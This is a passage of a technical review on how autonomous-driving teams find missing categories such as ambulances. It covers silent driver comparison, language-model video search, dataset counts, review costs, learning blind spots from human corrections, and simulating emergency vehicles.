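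A plan that differs from the driver's is often just as good. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of rare driving scenes, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's plan received the score of the best-rated path it stayed close to, with a reduction if it strayed too far. Across 19 submitted models, this score had only a mild positive correlation with closeness to the path the car drove. One of the models closest to the driven paths scored lower than most of the others. Reviewers of silent comparisons should therefore expect many disagreements with the driver to be harmless and some small ones to matter.

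The disagreement between driver and policy can also be brief. Once the driver has braked, the policy receives the inputs of a slow car and may plan to stay slow, so the software has to compare the two continuously rather than every few seconds. If the driver makes the same mistake as the policy, the software records no disagreement. For example, a silent comparison with any of the five other drivers who passed the Austin school bus in January 2026 would probably have recorded agreement. A fleet without human drivers cannot use the method, although its developer can still run it on test cars.

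Even when a driver clearly reacts to something, a reviewer still has to work out which hazard caused the reaction. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) annotates dashcam videos with the moment when the driver began to react to a hazard. At that moment, between 1 and 18 potential hazards were in view, most often three.

### Searching video with language models

Language models let a designer search recordings by description, such as for cars that wait although the road ahead is clear. The RefAV benchmark tests this with 10,000 queries on 1,000 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public dataset that labels 30 categories of object. *SMc2f* (2026), which proposes a search method, describes the task as deciding whether the event occurs in a recording, finding when it starts and ends, and tracking everyone involved.

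Davidson and colleagues got their best results by having a language model turn each query into a short program that combines ready-made functions, such as "turning" or "accelerating", and applies them to the tracked boxes. They evaluated it with HOTA-Temporal, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a method finds the right objects at the right times. The method scored 50.1 with boxes from automatic tracking and 64.8 with boxes that people had checked, so even with near-perfect tracking it missed or wrongly matched many events. It failed on queries about weather and lighting, for which it had no functions.

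In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added eleven functions that query a model that interprets images about details such as an object's exact type, the state of the road surface, a pedestrian's actions and whether a vehicle has something attached to it. Together with more robust versions of the movement functions, these raised the score on the validation recordings from 24.04 to 31.46. The finished system came third in the 2026 challenge with 36.38, and the winner scored 38.50. The best entry that Davidson and colleagues list for 2025 scored 53.4, but the drop since then seems to reflect a change in the test rather than worse methods, because a simple program-writing baseline also fell, from 50.1 to 22.14.

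Both systems return only objects that already have a tracked box, so they can find an ambulance tracked under another label but not a mattress that the tracker missed. Cao and colleagues also use an image model to delete boxes that look like false detections. This cleans up the tracks but might remove an unusual object that the model doesn't recognise.

When an event is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real finds. The 2026 system had the best balanced accuracy in the challenge for individual moments, at 77.21 percent. Suppose a search is right 77 percent of the time, both on moments with the event and on moments without it, and the event fills one moment in 10,000. Only about one flag in 3,000 would then be real. The benchmark doesn't reveal this problem because Davidson and colleagues sampled 8,000 matching pairs of query and recording and only 2,000 non-matching pairs. They also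 consider their method too slow for practical use. A team with a large fleet would do better to first apply rules that take little compute, then run the language model on what remains.

### Reports from the public and emergency services

A car that confidently drives past a school bus's stop arm may produce none of these flags. Cameras on school buses and a media report revealed Waymo's violations. Police officers and firefighters can also explain what the car should have done, which may not be clear from a recording.

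Most reports give little more than a time and a place, so the company has to keep its recordings long enough to look up the event. It also needs to give fire crews a way to send a report without searching for the right office. Reports don't cover failures that nobody notices, and they arrive only after a car has failed on a public road, so they should supplement the other methods.

### Grouping, reviewing and naming

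Waymo's dataset is the best documented example of grouping and review. Xu and colleagues sorted driving logs into eleven groups, using rules based on automatic labels for objects, their tracks, their predicted movements and the map. The "special vehicles" group covers emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over. "Foreign object debris" includes animals, flooded roads and roadside fires, and "construction" includes uniformed people who direct traffic. The team used Gemini, Google's model for text and images, to search its database for rare objects that the rules might not cover.

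In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, the automatic search flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Reviewers kept 30 percent of those, about 0.03 percent of the total. The trial did not measure how many rare scenes the search missed, which would require reviewing a random sample of unflagged miles. The groups also include busy intersections and cars that cut in, which a simulator can often reproduce, so the figure is not a rate of omissions.

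The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours, although that many segments would last about 22 hours. The segments contain images from eight cameras and the car's route and motion, so they show no sign of a siren unless the vehicle's lights are visible.

Xu and colleagues had their labellers watch the whole segment before choosing the earliest moment at which the critical event was visible, then write down why they chose it. This reason can also help name the object. For example, "white van with lights" is a poor name if the reason for stopping was that the van was an ambulance on a call.

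The COOOL challenge tests whether software can take over part of this work. It consists of about 200 dashcam videos whose hazards often fall outside the usual labels, such as kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and drifting plastic bags. A system must identify when the driver reacts, which objects are hazardous and what they are called. Its score is its average accuracy on the three tasks. To discourage guessing, AlShami and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of true hazards or the number of guesses, whichever is larger. A system that names ten objects to catch one real hazard therefore scores 10 percent.

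But the organisers give every system a list of boxes along with the video. The challenge therefore tests whether a system can pick out and name a plastic bag once it has a box, not whether it would separate the bag from the background. Distant hazards are still difficult, since more than 10,000 of the annotations are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which describes one entry, notes that the videos come from different parts of the world. A designer can use them to find categories, but not to establish how common those categories are in Phoenix. *2COOOL* (2025) introduces the organisers' second workshop, which continued the work.

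### Counting the rare categories

The nuScenes team picked its 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, partly to include rare objects such as ambulances (*nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). The counts below come from *NuScenes Dataset*, an unofficial data card that reproduces the dataset's own table. *nuScenes by Motional*, published by Scale AI, which drew the bounding boxes, gives the same number of cars. The last column shows what happened to each category in the dataset's standard detection test.

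| Category | Boxes | Share of all 1,166,187 boxes | In the detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 49 | 1 in 23,800 | Left out |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 1 in 2,300 | Left out |
| Police vehicle | 638 | 1 in 1,800 | Left out |
| Police officer | 727 | 1 in 1,600 | Merged with pedestrians |
| Animal | 787 | 1 in 1,500 | Left out |
| Articulated bus | 1,820 | 1 in 640 | Merged with other buses |
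| Car | 493,322 | 1 in 2.4 | Kept |

Boxes are a misleading unit for counting rare objects. Annotators labelled the scenes twice a second, so 49 boxes amount to about 25 seconds of one ambulance in view. Since a scene lasts 20 seconds, the boxes may come from as few as two ambulances. They also can't be used to calculate a rate, because the team chose scenes for their rare objects. A designer can estimate a rate by counting separate encounters in randomly selected driving and dividing by the hours. For example, six encounters with ambulances on call in 2,000 random hours would be one every 333 hours. Such counts also help estimate how much remains unseen, which a later section covers.

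Researchers may leave a category unused even after it has been named and counted. Caesar and colleagues chose scenes partly for their ambulances, but the detection test has no ambulance class. For that test, they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) trained on nuImages after merging emergency vehicles into "car" and dropping animals as too infrequent. *SalienDet* (2023), which is about detecting unknown objects, did the same, and because it treated cars as known, it treated ambulances as known too. These choices are reasonable for measuring average accuracy, but they again omit categories that someone had already found and labelled.

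### What a review costs

The numbers in this example are invented. A team records 1,000 hours of driving and can set its flagging software to a strict or a loose threshold. A flag is "real" if the flagged recording contains something the simulator cannot reproduce, and one real flag in ten reveals a category the team has not yet named. Reviewing a flag takes three minutes, and reviewers cost $40 an hour.

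| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 hours | 400 | 4,000 |
| Share that are real | 5% | 1% |
| Real flags | 20 | 40 |
| New categories | 2 | 4 |
| Hours of review | 20 | 200 |
| Cost of review | $800 | $8,000 |
| Review cost per new category | $400 | $2,000 |

If $m$ is the number of minutes per review, $w$ the hourly wage, $r$ the share of flags that are real and $n$ the share of real flags that contain a new category, the review cost per new category is

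$$\frac{m\,w}{60\,r\,n}$$

The number of flags cancels out. It determines how many reviewers the team needs but not what each discovery costs.

The strict threshold looks cheaper only if the recordings are free. Suppose the team has to pay $50 an hour for a car and driver, or $50,000 in all. Each new category then costs $25,400 in total with the strict threshold and $14,500 with the loose one. A company with a large fleet gets its recordings as a by-product and can discard doubtful flags, but a small team that pays for every hour of driving should review more of what it records.

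Grouping similar flags can reduce the cost of review but also hide new categories. If software sorts the 4,000 flags from the loose threshold into 500 groups and reviewers watch one example from each, the review costs $1,000 instead of $8,000. But the software may put an ambulance in a group of vans, where reviewers could miss it. If grouping hides half of the new categories, the total cost per category rises to $25,500, which eliminates the loose threshold's advantage. Reviewers should therefore watch several examples from large groups.

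The review cost per discovery also rises as the search finds more categories, because more of the real flags repeat categories the team already knows. If only one real flag in 200 contains a new category, the cost at the strict threshold rises from $400 to $8,000 per discovery.

### Staging encounters on purpose

Once developers know that a category is missing, they can stage encounters with it instead of waiting for them to happen. Waymo did this in June 2017 with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona. CNNMoney (2017) reported that the city closed a street for about half a day and brought in ambulances, police cars, fire engines and police motorcycles for a handful of Waymo's vans to encounter. At the time, the person behind the wheel still had to take over when an ambulance approached with its lights and siren on, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo Tests Self-Driving Car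 Responses To Emergency Vehicles In Chandler*.

Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017) explains that the emergency vehicles followed, passed and led the vans at various speeds, distances and angles, by day and by night. The vans recorded images and sound. Waymo said its new microphones could pick up sounds from twice as far away as the previous ones, and that it was teaching the software to work out a siren's direction. Direction matters because a car may need to pull over for a siren behind it but yield at an intersection for one ahead. Waymo gave no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much these recordings improved the software.

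Half a day of staging can yield far more footage of ambulances than the roughly 25 seconds in nuScenes, and developers can choose angles that ordinary driving rarely provides. However, a closed street has few ordinary drivers, so the recordings probably show little of how traffic makes way for an ambulance. A designer would still need public-road recordings to make simulated drivers react realistically. Staging also covers only the situations its organisers think of. Waymo's account describes moving emergency vehicles, whereas the July 2026 federal letter to developers of driverless cars also included complaints about cars that drove into emergency scenes, where fire engines are parked and firefighters are on foot.

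## Learning the policy's blind spots from human demonstrations and corrections

A 2018 method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues starts from the policy's errors. An oracle either does the task itself or supervises the policy in the real world, and a program learns from the oracle's demonstrations or corrections which situations are probably blind spots. Nobody has to work out which object the simulator lacks, as a reviewer watching recordings must. If a safety driver takes the wheel when an ambulance approaches, the takeover labels "large white vehicle close behind" as a probable blind spot, even if the word "ambulance" never appears in the data.

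The method needs a limited number of labels from the oracle and a policy fully trained in simulation. It produces a threshold and a classifier that estimates how likely each situation is to be a blind spot. When the estimate exceeds the threshold, the policy requests help instead of acting.

### Why one bad label outweighs many good ones

A label is 0 if the policy's action was acceptable and 1 if it was not. The oracle judges the real situation, but the program can record the label only under the policy's representation of that situation. Suppose a safety driver lets the car drive on in front of nine delivery vans and intervenes once, for an ambulance. The program records all ten labels under "large white vehicle close behind", nine of them 0 and one 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise.

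One unacceptable case makes a situation a blind spot, so the single 1 is enough to identify it. No number of 0s could rule out a blind spot, because the next white vehicle may be an ambulance. A majority vote would be the wrong method here because, as MIT CSAIL points out, it would declare a situation safe if the policy acted correctly nine times out of ten.

Demonstrations add a different error, action mismatch noise. As in silent comparison, the program compares the oracle's actions with the policy's and records a 1 when they differ, even if both are acceptable. Some of the 1s are therefore false, and a program that treated every 1 as a blind spot would ask for help constantly. Corrections avoid this problem because the oracle reacts to the policy's own actions. The label is 1 if the oracle interrupts and 0 if it stays silent.

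### Combining the labels

To weigh conflicting labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979 and is now common in crowdsourcing. It estimates how many situations are blind spots and how often blind spots and safe situations produce each label, without ever seeing a correct answer. For a situation with $n_0$ acceptable and $n_1$ unacceptable labels, the probability of a blind spot is

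$$\frac{\alpha\,q^{n_0}(1-q)^{n_1}}{\alpha\,q^{n_0}(1-q)^{n_1}+(1-\alpha)\,r^{n_0}(1-r)^{n_1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of situations that are blind spots, $q$ is the chance that a blind spot is labeled acceptable, and $r$ is the chance that a safe situation is. If the oracle judges the policy's own actions, a safe situation is never labeled unacceptable, so the researchers fix $r$ at 1.

Let $\alpha$ be 10 percent and $q$ 80 percent. After five acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones, the probability is

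$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8^5}{0.1\times 0.8^5+0.9}=\frac{0.0328}{0.9328}\approx 3.5\%$$

One unacceptable label makes the second term in the denominator zero and raises the probability to 100 percent, no matter how many acceptable labels came before it. The same label is much weaker evidence when it comes from unreviewed demonstrations. If safe situations produce a mismatch one time in ten, so that $r$ is 0.9, a single mismatch raises the probability only from 10 to 18 percent.

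The algorithm then uses these probabilities to revise $\alpha$ and $q$, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until the values settle. Suppose it has ten situations, each with five labels from direct feedback. Nine have only acceptable labels, and the tenth has two unacceptable ones. The first round gives each of the nine a 3.5 percent probability of being a blind spot, and the tenth 100 percent. The new $\alpha$ is the average of these probabilities, 13.2 percent. The new $q$ is the share of acceptable labels, with each label weighted by the probability that its situation is a blind spot, or 69.6 percent. With these values, the probability for each of the nine falls to 2.4 percent, and it eventually settles near 1.4 percent.

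The result is fragile when unacceptable labels are scarce. If the tenth situation had only one unacceptable label, the blind-spot probability for the other nine would rise from 3.5 to 6.2 to 8.5 percent and keep rising. One unacceptable label in fifty fits slightly better with every situation being a blind spot that rarely produces such a label than with only one situation being a blind spot.

Ambulances are rarer in reality than these numbers imply. If two large white vehicles in a thousand are ambulances on a call, $q$ is 0.998, and five acceptable labels lower the probability only from 10 to 9.9 percent. Reaching 3.5 percent would take about 560 acceptable labels for that one situation.

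### Extending the labels to new situations

The oracle will label only some of the situations the policy can encounter, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict labels for the rest from the policy's own features. The training gives more weight to situations whose labels are more certain.

Blind spots are usually rare, and a classifier trained on 95 safe situations and 5 blind spots can be right 95 percent of the time by calling everything safe. The researchers therefore oversample the blind spots, repeating them in the training data until the two groups are the same size. This keeps the classifier from ignoring blind spots but makes it predict too many. To correct for that, they hold back 30 percent of the data and choose the threshold at which the share of predicted blind spots in that data matches the share estimated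 by Dawid-Skene. An error in that estimate therefore directly affects how often the policy asks for help.

### Two games with a hidden feature

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. Each game had a "simulator" version and a "real" version with something added. The oracle was a program trained in the real version with full information.

In Catcher, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. The policy receives the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's two coordinates, and earns more reward the closer the paddle is to the fruit. In the real version, some fruit on the right-hand side of the screen is bad, and the player should move away from it or lose 100 points for being directly underneath. The policy has no feature for the type of fruit, so it chases bad fruit too.

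In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The policy receives the heights of the bird and of the two pipes, the bird's speed and its distance from the pipes. In the simulator, it learns to fly high and swoop down. In the real version, some pipes are copper instead of steel and cause strong winds near the ground, and the bird should approach them low. Flying high near a copper pipe loses 100 points, but the policy cannot distinguish copper pipes from steel ones because its inputs don't include the material.

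The experiments used a strict oracle, which accepted only the best action, and a lenient one, which also accepted the mildest 95 percent of possible mistakes in Catcher and the mildest 70 percent in Flappy Bird.

The next table gives the F1 scores in Catcher. F1 combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1. "Seen" situations are those the oracle labelled.

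| How the labels were collected | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random situations, policy's action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random situations, actions compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches not reviewed | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
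| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Random sampling did best by a wide margin because it covered the whole game evenly. As the researchers acknowledge, it is also the least realistic condition, since nobody can place a car in randomly chosen traffic situations and ask a driver for feedback. Staged encounters on a closed street come closest, but somebody has to think of each encounter beforehand.

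Corrections scored higher with a lenient oracle than with a strict one, on both seen and unseen situations, while every other method scored lower with the lenient oracle. A strict oracle redirects the policy at the first small deviation, so the policy never gets far from the oracle's path. A lenient one lets the policy continue until the danger is serious, and so labels the situations that matter. On a public road, a safety driver who waits longer to intervene collects better labels but takes a greater risk.

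Dawid-Skene clearly outperformed a majority vote on random samples, but did no better than the vote with demonstrations from a lenient oracle. Of the conditions tested, the lenient oracle's demonstrations are the closest to silent comparison with an ordinary driver.

### Why demonstrations miss the dangerous situations

A good player moves away from bad fruit as soon as it appears, so the demonstrations contain many situations where bad fruit is far away and almost none where it is close. But the policy chases bad fruit, so it ends up in the situations that the demonstrations lack. Similarly, a driver who pulls over promptly for every ambulance provides no examples of still being in the lane with an ambulance right behind.

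In the games, having the oracle review the mismatches and remove the false 1s made things worse when the oracle was lenient. Moving towards bad fruit is only a small mistake while the fruit is far off, so the lenient oracle marks those situations safe. The policy then approaches the fruit without asking for help and reaches situations for which it has no labels. Without the review, the program treats every mismatch as a blind spot, so the policy asks for help while the fruit is still far away.

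The effect is clearest in Flappy Bird. Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the policy play the real version, and it asked the oracle for the best action whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot.

| When the policy asked for help | Strict: reward | Strict: queries | Lenient: reward | Lenient: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
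| As learned from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| As learned from unreviewed demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| As learned from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With corrections from a lenient oracle, the policy closed 58 percent of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14 percent of the time. It still did far worse than a policy that always asks. With reviewed demonstrations, it did worse than a policy that never asks. The researchers note that their threshold weights needless questions and missed blind spots equally, so a designer more worried about missed blind spots could lower it and accept more questions.

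Corrections can also miss blind spots. In Catcher with a lenient oracle, corrections led to less reward than unreviewed demonstrations, although the policy asked for help less often. The oracle always steered the policy away before it reached the worst situations, so the program had no labels for those either. When a round began with the paddle already close to bad fruit, the policy did not ask for help.

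### What the 2020 extensions changed

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a way to fill that gap without letting the policy run into danger. Their program uses the correction data to learn how one situation leads to the next. When the oracle interrupts, the program predicts where the policy would have gone and marks the next few situations as unacceptable too. In the game Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the policy play on, which on a road would mean letting it crash. The method also raised the reward in Flappy Bird. The predicted labels can land on safe situations, so the policy may query the oracle more often than necessary.

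They also tried adding corrections to demonstrations, which suits a company that already has many recordings of people driving. They kept the set of demonstration labels fixed, with 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird. As they added more corrections, the policy's reward rose in both games, and the classifier's F1 score also rose in Catcher.

The extension also drops the assumption that the oracle always chooses the best action. An ordinary driver often picks an action that is just good enough. The researchers imitated this by having the oracle choose at random among the acceptable actions. They also tested a policy that had not finished its training in the simulator. The table shows the results in Catcher, with 50,000 labels from demonstrations.

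| Oracle's actions | Simulator training | Dawid-Skene accuracy | F1, unseen | Reward | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Complete | 47.7% | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Acceptable | Complete | 92.9% | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Best | Cut short | 38.8% | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Acceptable | Cut short | 94.4% | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

The algorithm became much better at separating blind spots from safe situations when the oracle was less than perfect. A perfect oracle always agrees with the policy in some safe situations but only sometimes in others, and the algorithm mistook the second group for blind spots. An oracle that varies its actions occasionally disagrees with the policy in all safe situations, so these look alike, and the blind spots are easier to distinguish because they have many more mismatches.

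The reward nevertheless fell, from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm ranked situations well but underestimated how many were blind spots. This set the threshold too high, so the policy asked too rarely. More labels made this worse. The researchers conclude that relaxing both assumptions gives results as good as the original ones and occasionally better. That is true of label accuracy and F1, but not of the reward, which was 17.7 with both relaxed, and the classifier with the highest F1 led to the lowest reward.

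A mixed approach had some success. It used demonstrations from the perfect oracle, a third of the total, to estimate how common blind spots are, and the rest, from the varied oracle, to find them. A company could do something similar by having its most careful drivers record part of the data.

### When the person also has blind spots

The methods so far assume that the oracle always knows what is acceptable. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption and ask who should be in control when the policy and the person each have weaknesses. Their example is a policy that has never encountered an ambulance and a driver who recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable among large trucks on highways.

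In this study, the policy can perceive the relevant feature but learned to ignore it because the feature never mattered in the simulator, whereas in 2018 the policy lacked the feature it needed. For example, a car might detect flashing lights perfectly well but give them no weight.

The program first looks for features that the person uses and the policy ignores. It trains a simple model to predict the person's actions from everything the policy can perceive, and keeps the features that the model relies on. It then discards those that add nothing to what the policy already uses. For example, if the policy already measures the distance to the car ahead with one sensor, a camera feature with the same information is redundant.

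It then labels situations as blind spots for the policy or the person. When the two would act differently in a demonstration, the program records a blind spot for the policy if one of the newly found features is present, and for the person otherwise. In simulation, it assumes that the policy is right and records a blind spot for the person wherever the person's predicted action is worth much less than the policy's.

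The program still has to estimate how common each problem is outside both data sets. Let $\alpha_h$ be the share of real situations that are blind spots for the person, $\alpha_a$ the share that are blind spots for the policy, and $\alpha_n$ the share that both can handle. The researchers assume that the simulator contains only the first and last groups and the demonstrations only the last two:

$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n}=\alpha_h^{\text{sim}},\qquad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n}=\alpha_a^{\text{demo}},\qquad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1$$

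If the person has blind spots in 20 percent of simulated situations and the policy has them in 10 percent of demonstrated ones, then only the policy can handle about 18 percent of real-world situations, only the person can handle 8 percent, and either can handle 73 percent. The program uses these proportions to train one classifier for the person and one for the policy, then gives control to whichever has the lower predicted risk.

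One of the two test games is a three-lane highway whose simulator has cars and trucks but no ambulances. The joint system earned nearly as much reward as a hand-over rule trained directly on real-world rewards, and much more than the policy or the person alone. The search for relevant features was essential because the trees were green in the simulator and red in the real version. Without that search, the program treated red trees as a sign of a blind spot and always gave the person control. A novelty detector could make the same mistake.

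The "person" in these tests was another trained program. The equations also do not account for situations that neither party can handle. In the January 2026 school bus incident in Austin, the Waymo car was uncertain and the remote agent gave the wrong answer, so handing over control could not help.

### How far the assumptions hold

The classifier can work only if blind spots correlate with something the policy perceives. If ambulances are larger than most vans, for example, it can learn to flag the largest white vehicles. This was easy in the 2019 highway game, because the policy had 27 features for the positions of the nearest ambulances and only had to learn that they mattered. A real car may not have such features. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy feature that identifies 30 percent of ambulances. The program could learn to hand over control for those, but the other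 70 percent would remain a problem.

If an ambulance looks exactly like a van to the policy, the classifier can only flag every large white vehicle. It may assign full confidence to the situation being a blind spot even though only two in a thousand of these vehicles are ambulances, because it estimates whether danger is possible in a situation rather than how probable it is this time. In the earlier cost example, driving on has an expected cost of 0.2 per encounter, so asking every time is worthwhile only if a question costs less than that and the answer is right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave this weighing of costs to future work.

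The method also depends on an oracle that notices the danger and reacts in time. With corrections, the method treats a lack of intervention as approval, so an inattentive safety driver produces many false 0s. The Uber operator in Tempe, who looked up about a second before the crash, would have approved almost everything the car did beforehand. Needless interventions also make unacceptable labels less reliable. If a nervous driver interrupts in just 1 percent of safe situations, an unacceptable label in the earlier example raises the probability to only 69 percent instead of 100 percent.

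People who react slowly label errors too late. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake at 30 mph has travelled about 20 metres since the error began, so the program may attribute the error to the wrong situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the program should learn which earlier action the person meant. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) addresses a related problem, which is that people correct in different and imperfect ways. In its experiments, people used a steering wheel and pedals to correct recorded drives in a driving simulator. The system learns each person's style and adjusts the corrections for it.

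A driver's reliability can also change as the policy improves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the chance of a successful intervention depends on which failures the driver faces, and that the mix of failures changes with each version of the software. A driver who reliably caught the frequent errors of an old version may miss the rarer ones that remain in the new one. Warning the driver does not guarantee a safe takeover, according to earlier studies cited in *DeepTake* (2020), which predicts how drivers will respond when a car asks them to take over. DeepTake predicted whether drivers intended to take over with 96 percent accuracy, but how well they did it with only 83 percent accuracy.

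Finally, a game that describes each situation with three or five numbers is much simpler than a road. In Catcher, the same situation recurs often enough to collect many labels. A car's camera hardly ever produces the same image twice, so each image would have one label or none, too few for Dawid-Skene to combine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose grouping similar situations first, but grouping can hide an ambulance among vans, as it can when software sorts flagged recordings. By 2020, they had not tested the method with real people or on real vehicles.

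A year later, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, did identify the blind spots of human users as well as of trained policies. Their model separates errors caused by missing information from other errors, such as clumsy execution or a bad habit. A designer can then tell, for example, whether a car that fails to respond to sirens needs a microphone to detect them or better training in how to respond.

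### Interventions on driving systems and robots

Predicting failures can make driving safer even without a map of the policy's blind spots. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trains a second model to predict when a driving model is about to fail, so that a human driver can be alerted to take over. It defines failure by thresholds on speed and steering angle. The paper compared these alerts with alerts at regular intervals and alerts based on the driving model's own uncertainty, and found that failures were predictable enough to improve safety. The second model also has to learn from observed failures, so if none of them involve an ambulance, it has the same gap as the policy.

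Researchers disagree about whether demonstrations or corrections are easier to give. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected demonstrations to be easier, because corrections require constant monitoring. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) considers corrections less demanding than whole demonstrations, especially when the person and the machine perceive and move differently. Both can be right, since most adults can demonstrate how to drive a car but few can demonstrate how to move a robot arm with seven joints. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the robot chooses the format, asking for detailed corrections in a few situations and simple approval elsewhere, to get the most information for the person's effort.

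Most recent work uses interventions to improve the policy directly, not to learn where it fails. Corrections cannot help a policy that lacks the necessary feature, but a policy that works from camera images may already have the information, and then a correction can teach it to respond to it. *ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several successes of this kind. It reports that HIL-SERL, a 2025 system, combined demonstrations with live corrections and reached almost perfect results on several delicate tasks with real robot arms. It also cites H-DSAC, a 2025 driving system that learned from human interventions on real roads.

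In their own study, they corrected a parking policy in simulation and then ran it on a real car. They reconstructed five real car parks as photorealistic simulations, with 239 parking spaces, and started from a policy already trained in them. An operator watched from a bird's-eye view as the policy parked the car, and took over with a mouse and keyboard when it got stuck. After a failure, the program returned the car to an earlier point so that the operator could show how to recover. The program stored each failure with its successful correction and trained the policy on both.

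In 200 simulated trials, the success rate rose from 68.5 percent before the corrections to 88.0 percent after them. Another version used the same kind of human help but stored it the way HIL-SERL does, and it reached 72.0 percent. The researchers then gave each policy 20 attempts in a real car, a Changan CS55.

| Policy | Parked successfully | Near-collisions | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
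| Before corrections | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| With HIL-SERL's way of storing corrections | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| With failures and corrections paired | 80% | 5% | 15% |

The improvement from 55 to 80 percent is five more successes in 20 attempts. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gain at least that large about 9 percent of the time. The simulated result also shows an improvement, and it is more reliable because it comes from ten times as many trials.

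As corrections were added, performance rose quickly, peaked and then declined, though it stayed above the starting level. Yu and colleagues suspect that the training data had filled up with situations in which the operator intervened, and that the policy had started to copy the jerky movements of a mouse and keyboard. They expect a steering wheel and pedals to help. A team that trains on corrections should therefore keep testing the policy on ordinary situations and stop adding corrections when the results begin to fall.

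The operator gave every correction inside the simulator, so the policy learned to manoeuvre better among the simulated walls, pillars and parked cars. The corrections could not teach it about a shopping trolley or a child between two cars if the simulation had neither, because an operator can correct only the policy's responses to what appears on the screen. To find missing objects, a person has to supervise the policy in the real world, or at least judge its planned actions on real recordings.

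## Adding the missing category, or making the system cautious without it

Developers who know that their simulator lacks ambulances can add them, or keep the car out of situations where it would meet one. Developers who only suspect that something is missing can train the policy in more varied scenes, or prepare it to act acceptably around things it does not recognise. A team can combine these four approaches.

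### What a complete addition contains

A catalogue model of an ambulance supplies only its shape. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the behavior by linking CARLA to SUMO. SUMO computes how traffic responds to an emergency vehicle, and CARLA turns the result into steering, braking and sensor readings. The simulated ambulance can cross red lights and stop signs and drive on the shoulder.

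They programmed the other drivers separately. At the lowest emergency level, the siren is off and the other drivers drive as usual. At the middle level, the siren is on and drivers in the ambulance's way change lanes if they can. At the highest, they pull towards the edges of their lanes and wait until the ambulance has passed. A driver with no room to move tries again at each step of the simulation, so late reactions and half-cleared lanes arise from the traffic without being scripted.

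These reactions change what a car has to perceive and predict. Zhu and colleagues tested seven published programs for predicting vehicles' paths, without retraining them. The best was off by 1.88 meters on average over five seconds, whereas assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity gave an error of 1.44 meters. Laser-based detectors also found vehicles least reliably where traffic was clearing a path. Their mean average precision there was about 0.42, compared with 0.62 where the ambulance ran a red light. But the researchers used one recording per scene for these tests, so denser traffic might explain the detectors' results, and unfamiliar roads might explain some of the prediction errors.

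The sensor signature is less complete. The siren in this platform changes how simulated drivers behave but makes no sound. The cameras and laser are on the ambulance, so the recordings lack the view needed to train a car to yield, which is the view from the car itself. For their detection test, Zhu and colleagues labelled every vehicle as a car because they found no finer label in CARLA, so the test cannot measure whether a detector recognises an ambulance.

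A team could fix all this without simulating sound waves. It could put the sensors on the yielding car and feed the policy the output of a simulated siren detector, such as "siren behind, getting closer". The simulated detector should make mistakes as often as the real one does in staged recordings like Waymo's in Chandler. If it never makes mistakes, the policy will learn to rely on it too much.

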